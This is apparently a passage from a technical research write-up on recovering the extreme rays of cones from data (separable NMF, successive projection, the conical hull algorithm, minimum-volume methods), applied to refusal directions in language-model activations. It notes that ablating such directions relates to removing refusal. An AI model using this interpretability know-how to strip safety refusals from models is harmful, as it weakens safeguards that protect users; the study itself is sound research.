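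For non-negative data, $g$ can be the vector of ones, which divides each point by the sum of its coordinates. With activations, that sum can be zero or negative, so an experimenter has to search for $g$. The choice of $g$ also matters when the data contain errors. *Overlapping Clustering Models, and One (class) SVM to Bind Them All* (Mao, Sarkar and Chakrabarti, 2018) warns that rescaling points onto a poorly chosen surface moves some of them far away and magnifies their errors. For example, take the wedge between $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and suppose $(1,1)$ is measured as $(1,1.05)$. With $g = (1,0)$, the rescaled point is off by only 0.05. With $g = (1,-0.9)$, which is also valid, the correct position is $(10,10)$ and the measured one is about $(18.2, 19.1)$, an error of more than 12.

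Scaling every point to length one avoids the choice of $g$, but it puts the points on a sphere, where mixtures are as long as anchors. For data on a sphere, Mao and colleagues use a one-class support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that separates all the points from the origin by the widest margin:

$$\text{maximise } b \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^{\top}y_i \ge b \ \text{ for all } i, \qquad \lVert w\rVert \le 1.$$

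In noiseless data with linearly independent rays, every point that touches this boundary is an extreme ray. But all the extreme rays touch it only if $w$ is a combination of them with every weight positive. For example, if two rays are perpendicular and a third has a cosine of 0.6 with both, the third doesn't touch the boundary and the method misses it. The vector $w$ is still useful in that case because it is a valid $g$, and its minimum cosine with the data points is the largest possible.

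### Testing each point

The most direct method tests every point in turn. In *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011), Arora, Ge and colleagues use a linear program that tries to rebuild each point from the others:

$$x_j = \sum_{i \ne j} c_i x_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0.$$

A data point $x_j$ lies on an extreme ray if it cannot be written as a combination of the other points with nonnegative coefficients. "Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization – Provably" calls such a point a "loner". The paper normalises the data first and requires the coefficients to add up to one, but without that requirement the test also works on unnormalised data. The test has to ignore other points on the same ray as $x_j$, because otherwise two points on the same extreme ray could each be rebuilt from the other and both would fail.

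For example, the data might consist of three anchors, $(4,0,0)$, $(0,3,0)$ and $(1,1,2)$, and two mixtures. The first mixture, $(2,1.5,0)$, is the average of the first two anchors, and the second, $(5/3,4/3,2/3)$, is the average of all three. Both mixtures fail the test because they are nonnegative combinations of the anchors. The anchor $(1,1,2)$ passes because no nonnegative combination of the other points equals it. Only $(5/3,4/3,2/3)$ among them has a positive third coordinate, so reaching 2 would take three copies of it. The first coordinate would then be at least 5, and no point has a negative coordinate to reduce it to 1.

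The test doesn't require an estimate of the number of rays, but it involves solving $n$ linear programs with $n-1$ unknowns each. The version for noisy data also requires the experimenter to know the noise level and how far each anchor lies from the averages of the others.

In *Factoring nonnegative matrices with linear programs* (2012), Bittorf, Recht and colleagues replace the $n$ programs with a single one. It looks for an $n \times n$ matrix $C$ that rebuilds the normalised data from itself, $Y = YC$, under the constraints

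$$0 \le C_{ij} \le C_{ii} \le 1, \qquad \sum_i C_{ii} = k.$$

The diagonal entry $C_{ii}$ limits how much point $i$ can contribute to any other point. The diagonal entries must sum to $k$, so only a few points can contribute much, and these are the candidate anchors. The drawback is that $C$ has $n^2$ entries, or 100 million for 10,000 activations.

Discarding the obvious mixtures first can reduce the computation. Mizutani (2025), in *Hyperspectral Image Data Reduction for Endmember Extraction*, removed every pixel inside the conic hull of the others, which cut one image from 9,025 pixels to 20 and a larger one, Urban, from about 100,000 to 483. The linear program had taken 8 hours on the full Urban image, even with a specialised solver. Running it repeatedly on the remaining pixels plus a random sample of discarded ones, then averaging the results, took 16 minutes and was about as accurate.

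### Successive projection

The successive projection algorithm is much faster because it only has to compare lengths. It starts with the normalised data and repeats two steps:

1. Select the longest vector $u$.
2. Remove from every vector $y$ its component along $u$, replacing $y$ with $y - \hat u\hat u^{\top}y$, where $\hat u = u/\lVert u\rVert$.

The procedure stops after $k$ selections, or when all the vectors are zero. The second step is the same operation as directional ablation, applied to a data set instead of a running model.

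A weighted average of different vectors is shorter than the longest of them, so the longest vector in normalised data must be an anchor. After the removal step, every remaining vector is still the same weighted average of the shortened anchors, so the argument applies again. Gillis and Vavasis use this argument to prove that the algorithm finds every anchor in noiseless data if the anchors are linearly independent.

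The five example points are already normalised, since each mixture is a weighted average of the anchors. Their lengths change as follows:

| Point | At the start | After removing the direction of $(4,0,0)$ | After also removing the direction of $(0,3,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(4,0,0)$ | **4** | 0 | 0 |
| $(0,3,0)$ | 3 | **3** | 0 |
| $(1,1,2)$ | 2.45 | 2.24 | **2** |
| $(2,1.5,0)$ | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
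| $(5/3,4/3,2/3)$ | 2.24 | 1.49 | 0.67 |

The algorithm selects $(4,0,0)$, then $(0,3,0)$, then $(1,1,2)$. The mixture $(2,1.5,0)$ starts out longer than the anchor $(1,1,2)$ but is never the longest vector left.

Tripling that mixture to $(6,4.5,0)$ keeps it on the same ray, so the cone doesn't change, but the mixture's length is now 7.5 and the algorithm selects it first. In the next step, $(4,0,0)$ and $(0,3,0)$ tie, each with a remaining length of 2.4. Whichever one the algorithm selects, the other's remaining length drops to zero, so it is never selected. For example, if the algorithm selects $(4,0,0)$, it then selects $(1,1,2)$ and stops without finding $(0,3,0)$.

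The algorithm's output doesn't reveal the mistake, because every vector has shrunk to zero, as in a correct run. The mistake shows up only when $H$ is fitted. Rebuilding $(0,3,0)$ from the selected points would require subtracting $(4,0,0)$, but the weights must be non-negative, so the best fit misses by about 2.4 for a point of length 3.

We can fix this by normalising the points, dividing each by the sum of its coordinates. The trebled mixture becomes about $(0.57,0.43,0)$, with length 0.71, while the anchors $(4,0,0)$ and $(0,3,0)$ become $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, each with length 1. The algorithm then correctly selects those two anchors, followed by the third.

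Even with normalisation, each selection uses up one dimension, so the algorithm can't find more rays than the data have dimensions. For a cone in three dimensions with 40 extreme rays, it would stop after three. *Successive Nonnegative Projection Algorithm for Robust Nonnegative Blind Source Separation* (Gillis, 2013) proposes a variant without this limit. It subtracts from each point the nearest point in the polytope formed by the selected points and the origin, rather than removing the whole component along the selected points. In tests with 20 rays in ten dimensions, the original algorithm never found more than ten, while the variant found all 20 when the noise was low.

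### The conical hull algorithm

The algorithm that Kumar and colleagues developed, called XRAY, builds the cone one ray at a time. At each stage it finds the nearest point to each activation $x_i$ within the current cone and subtracts it, leaving a residual $e_i$. It then picks an activation outside the cone and uses its residual to score all the data points:

$$\text{score}(x_j) = \frac{e_i^{\top}x_j}{g^{\top}x_j}.$$

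The point with the highest score becomes the next anchor. The algorithm then recomputes the residuals for the larger cone and repeats the process.

The highest score belongs to a new extreme ray unless there is a tie. Rays already in the cone can't score above zero, because if $e_i$ had a positive inner product with one of them, adding a little of that ray to the nearest point would bring it closer to $x_i$. But $x_i$ has a positive score, since $e_i^{\top}x_i = \lVert e_i\rVert^2$, so the highest-scoring ray isn't already in the cone. Dividing by $g^{\top}x_j$ normalises the points, and every normalised point is a weighted average of the corners. Its score is the same weighted average of the corners' scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

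Trebling the mixture therefore does not make the algorithm select it. The cone is empty at first, so each point is its own residual. If the algorithm uses the longest residual, which is the trebled mixture $(6,4.5,0)$, and $g = (1,1,1)$, the scores are 6 for $(4,0,0)$, 5.36 for the trebled mixture, 4.5 for $(0,3,0)$, 4.36 for the other mixture and 2.63 for $(1,1,2)$. The algorithm selects $(4,0,0)$ first, then $(0,3,0)$ and $(1,1,2)$.

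The anchors don't have to be linearly independent, so the algorithm can find all forty rays of the three-dimensional cone. It can also handle activations, which can have negative entries. Kumar and colleagues note that $g$ just needs a positive inner product with every data point, and their proof requires only this. Gillis's statement that the algorithm applies only to non-negative data is true of the standard implementation, where $g$ is the vector of ones.

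If two points tie for the highest score, both are extreme rays and the algorithm can add them both. If more than two tie, some may be mixtures of the others, so Kumar and colleagues recommend running the algorithm again on the tied points alone. Gillis warns that without this step the algorithm can miss a ray even in noiseless data.

The scores include the normalisation, so the experimenter doesn't have to rescale the data beforehand, which can be an advantage. Kumar and colleagues used the algorithm to choose 100 representative words from news articles, then trained a classifier to identify each article's topic from those words. The classifier was 84.5 per cent accurate with words chosen from the original data, but 21.1 per cent accurate when they had first divided each word's vector by its sum. They attribute the drop to losing the usual weighting of words by importance. Rescaling also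 gives rare words as much influence as common ones on which residual the algorithm uses, although rare words have short vectors that are probably the noisiest.

### What the methods cost and assume

The Urban image allows a rough comparison of speed. Gillis timed successive projection, its variant and the conical hull algorithm on a laptop, using each to find eight materials in 94,249 pixels at 162 wavelengths. Mizutani timed the single linear program separately.

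| Method | Main cost | Time on Urban | Normalise first? | Can find more rays than dimensions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear program per point | $n$ programs with $n-1$ unknowns | not reported | no | yes |
| Single linear program | one program with $n^2$ unknowns | 8 hours | yes | yes |
| Successive projection | about $6mnk$ arithmetic operations | under half a second | yes | no |
| Successive projection variant | $n$ constrained least-squares fits per ray | about a minute | yes | yes |
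| Conical hull algorithm | $n$ non-negative least-squares fits per ray | about half a minute | no | yes |

Successive projection was the fastest method but the least accurate. Rebuilding the image from the eight pixels it selected gave an error of 9.45 per cent, compared with 6.82 per cent for the conical hull algorithm and 5.64 per cent for the variant.

For language models, computing time is unlikely to be a serious obstacle to using either greedy method. Successive projection would need about 1.2 billion operations to find five rays in 10,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates, which a laptop can do in seconds. The conical hull algorithm needs more computation, but Kumar and colleagues used it to find 100 rays among 44,739 points in 19 minutes on an eight-core machine from around 2010. The single linear program would be practical only after discarding most of the activations.

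### Choosing the number of rays

Testing each point in noiseless data finds exactly the extreme rays, so their number doesn't have to be chosen. In real data, the test finds far too many. On the Urban image, 483 pixels remained after Mizutani's removal step, although Gillis looked for only eight materials. Kumar and colleagues warn that in noisy data with many dimensions, almost every point can look like an extreme ray.

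Greedy methods make it easier to compare different numbers of rays because they add one anchor at a time, so a run that finds ten also gives the method's answer for nine. Gillis and Vavasis suggest stopping when the remaining vectors are shorter than a chosen threshold. Kumar and colleagues suggest stopping when a new anchor improves the fit too little, or choosing the number that works best on held-out data. Held-out data are safer because adding a ray never worsens the fit to the original data.

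For a cone, the held-out error should come from a non-negative fit. With the tripled mixture, the three points that successive projection selected span the whole space, so a fit that allows negative coefficients has zero error even though one of the true rays is missing. The missing ray produces an error only when the coefficients must be non-negative.

### How a recovered cone differs from a searched one

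Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search chose basis vectors by their effect on refusal, so these vectors may not resemble any activation the model produces. A ray recovered from data is the activation of a particular prompt, so an experimenter can read that prompt and look for what sets it apart. The experimenter would still have to test whether the ray affects behaviour.

Gradient search fits a cone inside the set of directions that work, while recovery fits the smallest cone that contains all the data. A recovered cone can therefore grow when the experimenter adds prompts, and a single odd prompt can add a ray. The reliability of such a ray depends on noise and on the angles between the rays. Whether the extreme rays are the only possible answer depends on further conditions.

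Recovered rays can also meet at any angle, whereas the basis vectors in the refusal search had to be perpendicular. In the worked example, $(4,0,0)$ and $(1,1,2)$ have a cosine of 0.41, so the refusal search could not return both. In the two-dimensional toy model of refusal, the conical hull algorithm would find both edges of the 45-degree wedge if there were a prompt on each. Both edges correctly describe where the activations lie, but we can learn only by intervening that ablating the edge along $(1,1)$ doesn't remove refusal.

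## When the extreme rays are uniquely determined

Suppose a set of activations in a plane covers the directions from 20 to 70 degrees. The activations fit inside a cone with edges at 20 and 70 degrees, but also inside cones with edges at 10 and 80, at 0 and 90, or at −30 and 75. In each case, every activation is exactly a non-negative combination of the two edge directions. Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, pointed out that any cone with linearly independent rays fits inside a wider one, so requiring non-negative coefficients isn't enough on its own to determine the rays.

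For pixels, the rays must be non-negative too, so the edges must lie between 0 and 90 degrees. The lower edge can still lie anywhere from 0 to 20 degrees and the upper edge anywhere from 70 to 90. Activations can have negative coordinates, so they lack even this limit. Finding the true extreme rays therefore requires a further assumption about the data. If the assumption leaves only one possible set of rays, apart from their order and lengths, the rays are *identifiable* in the sense of *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017).

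### Separability

Separability is the assumption that every extreme ray contains at least one data point, called an anchor. Donoho and Stodden introduced it for images built from parts, where each part must have a pixel that belongs to no other part. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* applies it to documents, where each topic must have a word that no other topic uses. The closest parallel to activations is in audio, where each source must at some moment be the only one sounding, as Pan, Leplat and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Provably-Correct and Robust Convex Model for Smooth Separable NMF*.

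If every extreme ray has an anchor, the conic hull of the data contains all the rays and therefore the whole cone. The cone also contains all the data, so the hull and the cone are the same. The hull depends only on the data, and a pointed cone has exactly one set of extreme rays, so the data determine the rays uniquely.

But the data can't confirm the assumption. Any data set with a pointed conic hull has outermost points, and an algorithm will return them whether or not they are pure. If the true edges in the opening example are at 10 and 80 degrees, the algorithm still returns 20 and 70. The activation at 20 degrees is then a mixture of about five parts of the first component to one part of the second.

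### Prompts with only one reason for refusal

For refusal, separability means that each component of the behaviour has at least one prompt that triggers only that component. If a model has one component for hateful requests and another for dangerous ones, the data must include a hateful prompt that isn't dangerous and a dangerous prompt that isn't hateful.

Some refusals come close to having a single reason. The 11 kinds that Joad and colleagues studied include refusals of questions too incomplete to answer and of requests beyond the model's abilities, neither of which need involve harm. When Wang and colleagues told models to refuse everything and then asked about nuclear fission, the instruction was the only obvious reason to decline. It is harder to isolate one reason for refusing a harmful request. A request for help with poisoning a neighbour, for example, involves violence, crime and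 a dangerous substance. People who write harmful prompts to test refusal have little reason to separate these.

A prompt that seems to involve only one category of refusal may also be a mixture inside the model. Joad and colleagues found a core of features active across many kinds of refusal. If every refusal includes that core, then no prompt triggers the component for one category by itself. Donoho and Stodden met the same problem with 256 drawings of a swimmer whose four limbs could each take four positions. Factorisation recovered all 16 limb positions, but every drawing also contained the torso, and traces of it appeared in several of the recovered parts.

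A shared core also changes the angles between the rays. Let $s$ be the core and let $p$ and $q$ be the components specific to two categories, where all three are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. Prompts in the two categories produce the activations $s+p$ and $s+q$, so an algorithm would return those as the rays. Their cosine is 0.5, although $p$ and $q$ are perpendicular. Joad and colleagues' refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, so a shared core of this size is plausible. With such a core, the recovered rays would describe whole refusals rather than their components.

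### Prompts that lack a component

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, regard separability as a fragile assumption and describe a weaker one, the *sufficiently scattered condition*. It concerns the columns of $H$, each of which lists how much of the $k$ components one prompt contains. Write $\mathrm{cone}(H)$ for the conic hull of these columns. A pure prompt has only one non-zero coefficient, so under separability $\mathrm{cone}(H)$ consists of all vectors without negative entries. The weaker condition is that

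$$\Big\{x \in \mathbb{R}^k : \sum_{i=1}^k x_i \ge \sqrt{k-1}\,\lVert x\rVert\Big\} \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{cone}(H).$$

The set on the left is a round cone, which Donoho and Stodden called the "ice-cream cone". Its axis is the equal mixture of all the components, and it is just wide enough to touch every face of the non-negative region. In addition, the surface of $\mathrm{cone}(H)$ may touch the round cone only where the round cone touches those faces.

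With three components, we can draw the condition as a triangle. The corners are pure prompts, the sides are mixtures of two components, and the round cone appears as the triangle's inscribed circle. The prompts satisfy the condition if their convex hull contains this circle. For example, take six prompts that each mix two components in a ratio of 80 to 20, one for each ordered pair. Their convex hull is a hexagon that leaves out the triangle's corners but still contains the circle, because no component's share exceeds two thirds anywhere in the circle. The six prompts therefore satisfy the condition even though none of them is pure.

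The boundary requirement excludes the case where the larger share is exactly two thirds. In that case, the hexagon is regular and touches the circle at six points instead of three. Rotating the original triangle by 60 degrees gives a second triangle of the same size that also contains the hexagon, so the data don't determine which triangle is right.

This condition requires prompts that lack a component, rather than prompts with only one component. Gillis and Luce (2024) note in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* that each component must be absent from at least $k-1$ data points. With five components, each must be absent from at least four prompts. A varied set of harmful requests could plausibly meet this minimum, since many involve no hatred and many involve no weapons. But a core present in every refusal would violate the condition,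 because no prompt would lack it.

Having the minimum of $k-1$ zeros per component doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. Fu and colleagues report that this many zeros was nearly always enough in random matrices with 500 data points. But Gillis and Luce found that with only five data points per component, many random matrices failed the condition even when each point contained few components. Checking the condition is NP-hard in general, but their program took an average of 6.3 seconds or less for up to ten components with ten data points each. However, the program takes the coefficients as input, which an experimenter has only after fitting a cone.

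With two components, the weaker condition gives no advantage because the two conditions coincide, as Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) note in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*. The factor $\sqrt{k-1}$ is then 1, and squaring both sides of $x_1 + x_2 \ge \lVert x\rVert$ leaves $2x_1x_2 \ge 0$. The round cone is therefore the entire non-negative quadrant, and the data can fill it only if they include pure prompts on both edges. If the true edges are at 10 and 80 degrees and the data stop at 20 and 70, they satisfy neither condition.

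### The smallest cone that fits

When there are no anchors, the rays have to come from somewhere other than the data points. Craig proposed in 1994 to look for the smallest simplex that encloses the data, where a simplex is a triangle, a tetrahedron or their equivalent in higher dimensions. With the activations rescaled onto a flat cross-section, the problem is

$$\text{minimise } \det(W^{\top}W) \quad\text{subject to}\quad X = WH,\quad H \ge 0,\quad \text{each column of } H \text{ sums to } 1.$$

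The determinant measures the volume that the rays span. According to Fu and colleagues, two groups proved in 2015 that this procedure recovers the true rays if the coefficients are sufficiently scattered. The rays may have negative coordinates, as activations do, but their number must equal the rank of the data.

The proof depends on the round cone. Let $W'$ and $H'$ be another solution. Because the number of rays equals the rank, $H' = AH$ and $W' = WA^{-1}$ for some invertible matrix $A$ with rows $a_1, \dots, a_k$. The entries of $H'$ can't be negative, so every row $a_i$ belongs to the dual cone of $\mathrm{cone}(H)$. A larger cone has a smaller dual, and $\mathrm{cone}(H)$ contains the round cone, so every $a_i$ also belongs to the dual of the round cone. That dual consists of the vectors whose entries add up to at least their length. Writing $s_i$ for the sum of the entries of $a_i$,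 we get $\lVert a_i\rVert \le s_i$. The columns of $H$ and $H'$ all sum to one, which forces the columns of $A$ to sum to one as well, so the $s_i$ add up to $k$. Therefore

$$|\det A| \;\le\; \prod_{i=1}^k \lVert a_i\rVert \;\le\; \prod_{i=1}^k s_i \;\le\; \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k s_i\Big)^{k} = 1.$$

The first step uses Hadamard's inequality, and the last uses the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. Since $W' = WA^{-1}$, the other solution has at least as much volume as the true one. If the volumes are equal, the boundary requirement means that $A$ can only reorder the rays.

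None of the six 80-to-20 prompts is pure, so the three true components don't appear in the data. An anchor search returns all six prompts as extreme rays, whereas the minimum-volume method returns the three true components.

The constraint that each column of $H$ sums to one depends on rescaling the activations. Fu and colleagues avoid rescaling by requiring each component's coefficients to have the same sum over all the prompts. An experimenter can always meet this requirement by changing the lengths of the rays, and the uniqueness result still holds. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) reaches the same solution by making the coefficients as spread out as possible.

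The minimum-volume problem is harder to solve than a search for anchors. It also returns the smallest simplex that fits the data, even if the true one is larger. If the fitted $H$ passes the scatter check, we can conclude only that no other simplex of the same size or smaller fits.

### A cone needs an apex

Researchers developed these conditions for data such as pixels and word counts, where zero has a natural meaning. A black pixel reflects no light, and mixtures of materials start from there. No published study appears to have applied the conditions to refusal activations, and the geometry suggests that the choice of origin would be the first difficulty. An activation also encodes the current token, its position and much else that has nothing to do with refusal. A more realistic model is

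$$x_j = b + \sum_{i=1}^{k} h_{ij} w_i,$$

where $b$ is an offset that all the prompts share. The activations then form a cone with its apex at $b$, but the algorithms look for a cone with its apex at zero.

The four activations $(1,0)$, $(3,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$ lie in the 45-degree wedge between $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Adding an offset of $(0,5)$ moves them to $(1,5)$, $(3,5)$, $(1,6)$ and $(3,8)$. The outermost points as seen from the origin are now $(3,5)$ and $(1,6)$, which are only 21.5 degrees apart. An algorithm would return a cone less than half as wide as the true one, with both edges pointing in the wrong direction.

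If the offset is large, any data will look like a narrow cone. When all the activations lie within a distance of 1 from a point that is 10 from the origin, their directions all fall within 6 degrees of that point's direction, whatever shape the activations form. Raw activations may therefore pass the test for a pointed hull for reasons unrelated to refusal.

Subtracting the overall mean, a routine step before many analyses, eliminates the extreme rays. The mean of the four activations in the wedge is $(2,1)$, and subtracting it leaves $(-1,-1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,2)$. These surround the origin, so their conic hull is the whole plane, which has no extreme rays. Centring causes this problem with any data because centred activations add up to zero, so their inner products with any vector $g$ also add up to zero and can't all be positive.

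A better choice is to subtract the average activation on harmless prompts, assuming these contain none of the components. The result will depend on which harmless prompts the experimenter picks. Another option is to pair each refused prompt with a harmless version that differs in as few words as possible, and use the difference between their activations. The offset cancels even if it varies from pair to pair, provided the change in wording affects only the reasons for refusal.

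### More rays than dimensions

The uniqueness proof for the minimum-volume method requires linearly independent rays. If a cone has more rays than dimensions, the determinant $\det(W^{\top}W)$ is zero for every candidate, so minimizing it can't distinguish between them.

Separability still determines the rays in this case, because a pointed cone has only one set of extreme rays, however many there are. But it no longer determines the coefficients. For example, a pyramid in three dimensions can have the rays $(1,0,1)$, $(-1,0,1)$, $(0,1,1)$ and $(0,-1,1)$. The first two add up to $(0,0,2)$, and so do the last two. If these rays stood for four reasons to refuse, an activation at $(0,0,2)$ could be a mixture of the first two reasons or of the last two. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* shows that linearly dependent rays always allow this kind of ambiguity, and describes it as a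 serious defect in any account of the data.

This is a practical concern for refusal. If each of Joad and colleagues' 11 categories had its own extreme ray and an experimenter reduced the activations to five dimensions, there would be more rays than dimensions. The experimenter might find all 11 rays and still be unable to say which of them explain a particular refusal.

### Nearly every activation is a corner

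Reducing the number of dimensions is hard to avoid, because in a high-dimensional space almost every activation lies on an extreme ray. This is guaranteed when the activations are linearly independent, but it also happens when there are far more activations than dimensions.

Suppose that 10,000 activations, rescaled onto a flat cross-section, form a round Gaussian cloud with no structure. A point $y$, measured from the centre of the cloud, is a corner of the convex hull if it extends further in its own direction than every other point does. In 100 dimensions, $y$ is about 10 standard deviations from the centre, while the other points are normally distributed along that direction. The chance that any of the 10,000 points fails this test is less than one in a million, so almost certainly all of them are corners, and an exact search would report a cone with 10,000 extreme rays. In a two-dimensional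 cross-section, a random cloud of the same size would have about 14 corners.

An experimenter therefore has to project the activations onto a few directions first, for example with a singular value decomposition. A linear projection preserves non-negative combinations, so a cone projects to a cone and the coefficients still hold. But an extreme ray can be lost if its projection is a mixture of the others. In the earlier example with anchors at $(4,0,0)$, $(0,3,0)$ and $(1,1,2)$, dropping the third coordinate turns the last anchor into $(1,1)$, which is a mixture of $(4,0)$ and $(0,3)$. A singular value decomposition keeps the directions in which the data are largest overall, so it is most likely to lose a reason for refusal that few prompts trigger.

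A small number of rays is not by itself evidence of structure, since the random planar cloud has only 14 corners. We have to compare the number with what data without a cone would produce.

### A cone for any data on one side of a hyperplane

If the rays don't have to be data points, a good fit is even weaker evidence than a small number of rays. Any finite set of activations that spans $d$ dimensions and lies strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin fits exactly inside some cone with $d$ rays.

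To prove this, take a vector $g$ with $g^{\top}x_j > 0$ for every activation and rescale the activations as before, to $y_j = x_j/(g^{\top}x_j)$. The rescaled points lie on a flat surface of $d-1$ dimensions. There are finitely many of them, so a ball of some radius $\rho$ on that surface contains them all. A regular simplex on the surface with $d$ corners, each $(d-1)\rho$ from the ball's centre, encloses the ball. Every $y_j$ is then a weighted average of the corners. Multiplying this average by the positive number $g^{\top}x_j$ gives $x_j$ as a non-negative combination of the corners. The $d$ corners therefore generate a cone that contains every activation.

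Gillis and Kumar prove this result and its converse, that $d$ rays are never enough without such a hyperplane. They also show that a cone with $k$ rays can always fit the data at least as well as the best subspace of $k-1$ dimensions. For example, if four dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation in a set of refusal activations, measured from the origin, then regardless of what the model encodes, some cone with five rays captures at least 95 per cent.

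Held-out prompts don't solve the problem, because the simplex in the proof can be made large enough to contain most new activations as well. Fitting pixel data is a more demanding test because the rays must be non-negative. Gillis gives an example in which the data form a hexagon in cross-section and non-negativity confines the rays to a larger hexagon around it. If the outer hexagon is exactly twice as wide as the inner one, four triangles contain the inner hexagon and stay within the outer one. If the outer hexagon is any narrower, no triangle does, so a model with three rays fails. Rays fitted to activations have no such constraint, so a model with three rays can't fail for this reason.

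A cone fit can fail if its rays must be data points. If the activations fill a round cone in three dimensions, their cross-section is a disc. A triangle with its corners in the disc covers at most 41 per cent of it, so a cone fitted to any three data points would leave out most of the disc. The minimum-volume method would still enclose the disc in a triangle, but every rotation of that triangle would fit equally well.

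## How noise and nearly parallel rays limit recovery

The uniqueness results assume that every activation is an exact mixture of the rays. A real activation also reflects the prompt's topic, length and wording, and for this purpose all of that is noise. If $n_j$ is the noise in activation $j$, the model becomes

$$x_j = W h_j + n_j .$$

How much noise an algorithm can tolerate depends mainly on how close the rays in $W$ are to being linearly dependent.

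### What the theorem guarantees

Gillis and Vavasis proved a guarantee for successive projection, the algorithm that repeatedly selects the longest vector and removes its direction. Mizutani (2015), in *Robustness Analysis of Preconditioned Successive Projection Algorithm*, restates it using the condition number. The theorem assumes that the $k$ rays are linearly independent, that each has an anchor, and that each activation's coefficients add up to at most one after rescaling. Let $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest singular values of $W$, let $\kappa = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ be its condition number, and let $\varepsilon$ be a limit on the length of every noise vector. If

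$$\varepsilon < \min\!\Big(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{k-1}},\,\frac14\Big)\,\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{1+80\kappa^2},$$

the algorithm selects $k$ activations that match the $k$ rays one to one, each within a distance of $(1+80\kappa^2)\,\varepsilon$ from its ray.

To see what this means for nearly parallel rays, take five rays of length one in which every pair has the same cosine $c$. The matrix $W^{\top}W$ then has ones on its diagonal and $c$ everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are $1+4c$, for the vector of ones, and $1-c$, for any vector whose entries add up to zero. The singular values of $W$ are the square roots of these, so

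$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{1+4c}{1-c}} .$$

| Cosine between rays | $\kappa$ | $\kappa^2$ | Noise the theorem allows, as a share of ray length | Guaranteed error, as a multiple of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.31% | 81 |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 6 | 0.037% | 481 |
| 0.9 | 6.78 | 46 | 0.0021% | 3,681 |

The original theorem is somewhat less strict because it replaces $\kappa$ with $\rho$, the length of the longest ray divided by $\sigma_{\min}$, which is never larger than $\kappa$. For these five rays $\rho^2 = 1/(1-c)$, which rises from 1 to 2 to 10 as the cosine $c$ goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.9. At a cosine of 0.9, the theorem allows noise of up to 0.0099 per cent and guarantees an error of at most 801 times the noise.

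These are worst-case guarantees, which hold even if an adversary chooses the noise. Random noise does much less harm. Barbarino and Gillis (2024), in *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm*, tested ten well-conditioned rays in 40 dimensions, with 30 random data sets at each noise level. Successive projection found every anchor until the noise reached 13.6 per cent of the size of the data, although the theorem guarantees this only up to about 0.004 per cent for rays like these. Data that violate the theorem's condition may therefore still be usable. Conditioning also matters for random noise, however. When they raised the condition number to a million, the algorithm tolerated noise of only 0.0005 per cent.

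### Why nearly parallel rays are hard to tell apart

Successive projection relies on anchors being longer than mixtures, but the difference is small when rays are nearly parallel. An even mixture of two unit rays with cosine $c$ between them has length $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, which is 0.71 for perpendicular rays but 0.975 when $c = 0.9$. At $c = 0.9$, if noise shortens every anchor by 0.013 and lengthens the mixture by the same amount, the algorithm selects the mixture.

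Less noise causes a smaller mistake. A point that contains a small share $t$ of the second ray has a length of about $1-(1-c)t$. Noise can close a gap of $2\varepsilon$ between this point and the anchors, so the algorithm may accept a share of up to $2\varepsilon/(1-c)$. The two rays are $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ apart, which puts the selected point at a distance of about

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-c}\,\sqrt{2(1-c)} = \frac{2\sqrt2\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-c}}$$

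from the true ray. At a cosine of 0.9, that is about nine times the noise. The error grows with $\rho$ and not with its square, and Barbarino and Gillis prove that this holds for the first selected ray in general. Its error is at most $33\rho\varepsilon$ if the noise is no more than $\sigma_{\min}/(8\rho)$.

The squared factor comes from the later steps. They showed this with three rays, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,\tfrac12,-\delta)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\delta)$, for a small $\delta$. After the algorithm removes the direction of the first ray, the other two become $(\tfrac12,-\delta)$ and $(\tfrac12,\delta)$, which are only $2\delta$ apart, although the original rays are more than $\tfrac12$ apart. A mixture of the two is now almost as long as they are, yet the original mixture can be far from both rays. With $\delta = 0.1$ and noise of 0.001, the algorithm can select a point 0.029 from the nearest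 ray, which is 29 times the noise. Halving $\delta$ roughly quadruples this ratio. The squared factor is therefore unavoidable for this algorithm when there are three or more rays.

Equally spaced rays are easier to recover than those in this example. If every pair has a cosine of $c$, projecting out one ray leaves the distances between the others unchanged and lowers their cosines to $c/(1+c)$, or 0.47 when $c = 0.9$. Two cones with equally bad condition numbers can therefore differ considerably in how hard they are to recover. In either case, the first prompt the algorithm selects is more reliable than the later ones.

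### Methods that tolerate more noise

Barbarino and Gillis show that both selections avoid the squared factor when there are only two rays. For two unit rays with a cosine of 0.9, the noise limit rises from 0.0099 to 0.051 per cent of the ray length, and the error bound falls from 801 to 104 times the noise. The same improvement holds for three rays if the first step subtracts the selected point from all the others instead of projecting out its direction. This translated version requires coefficients that add to exactly one.

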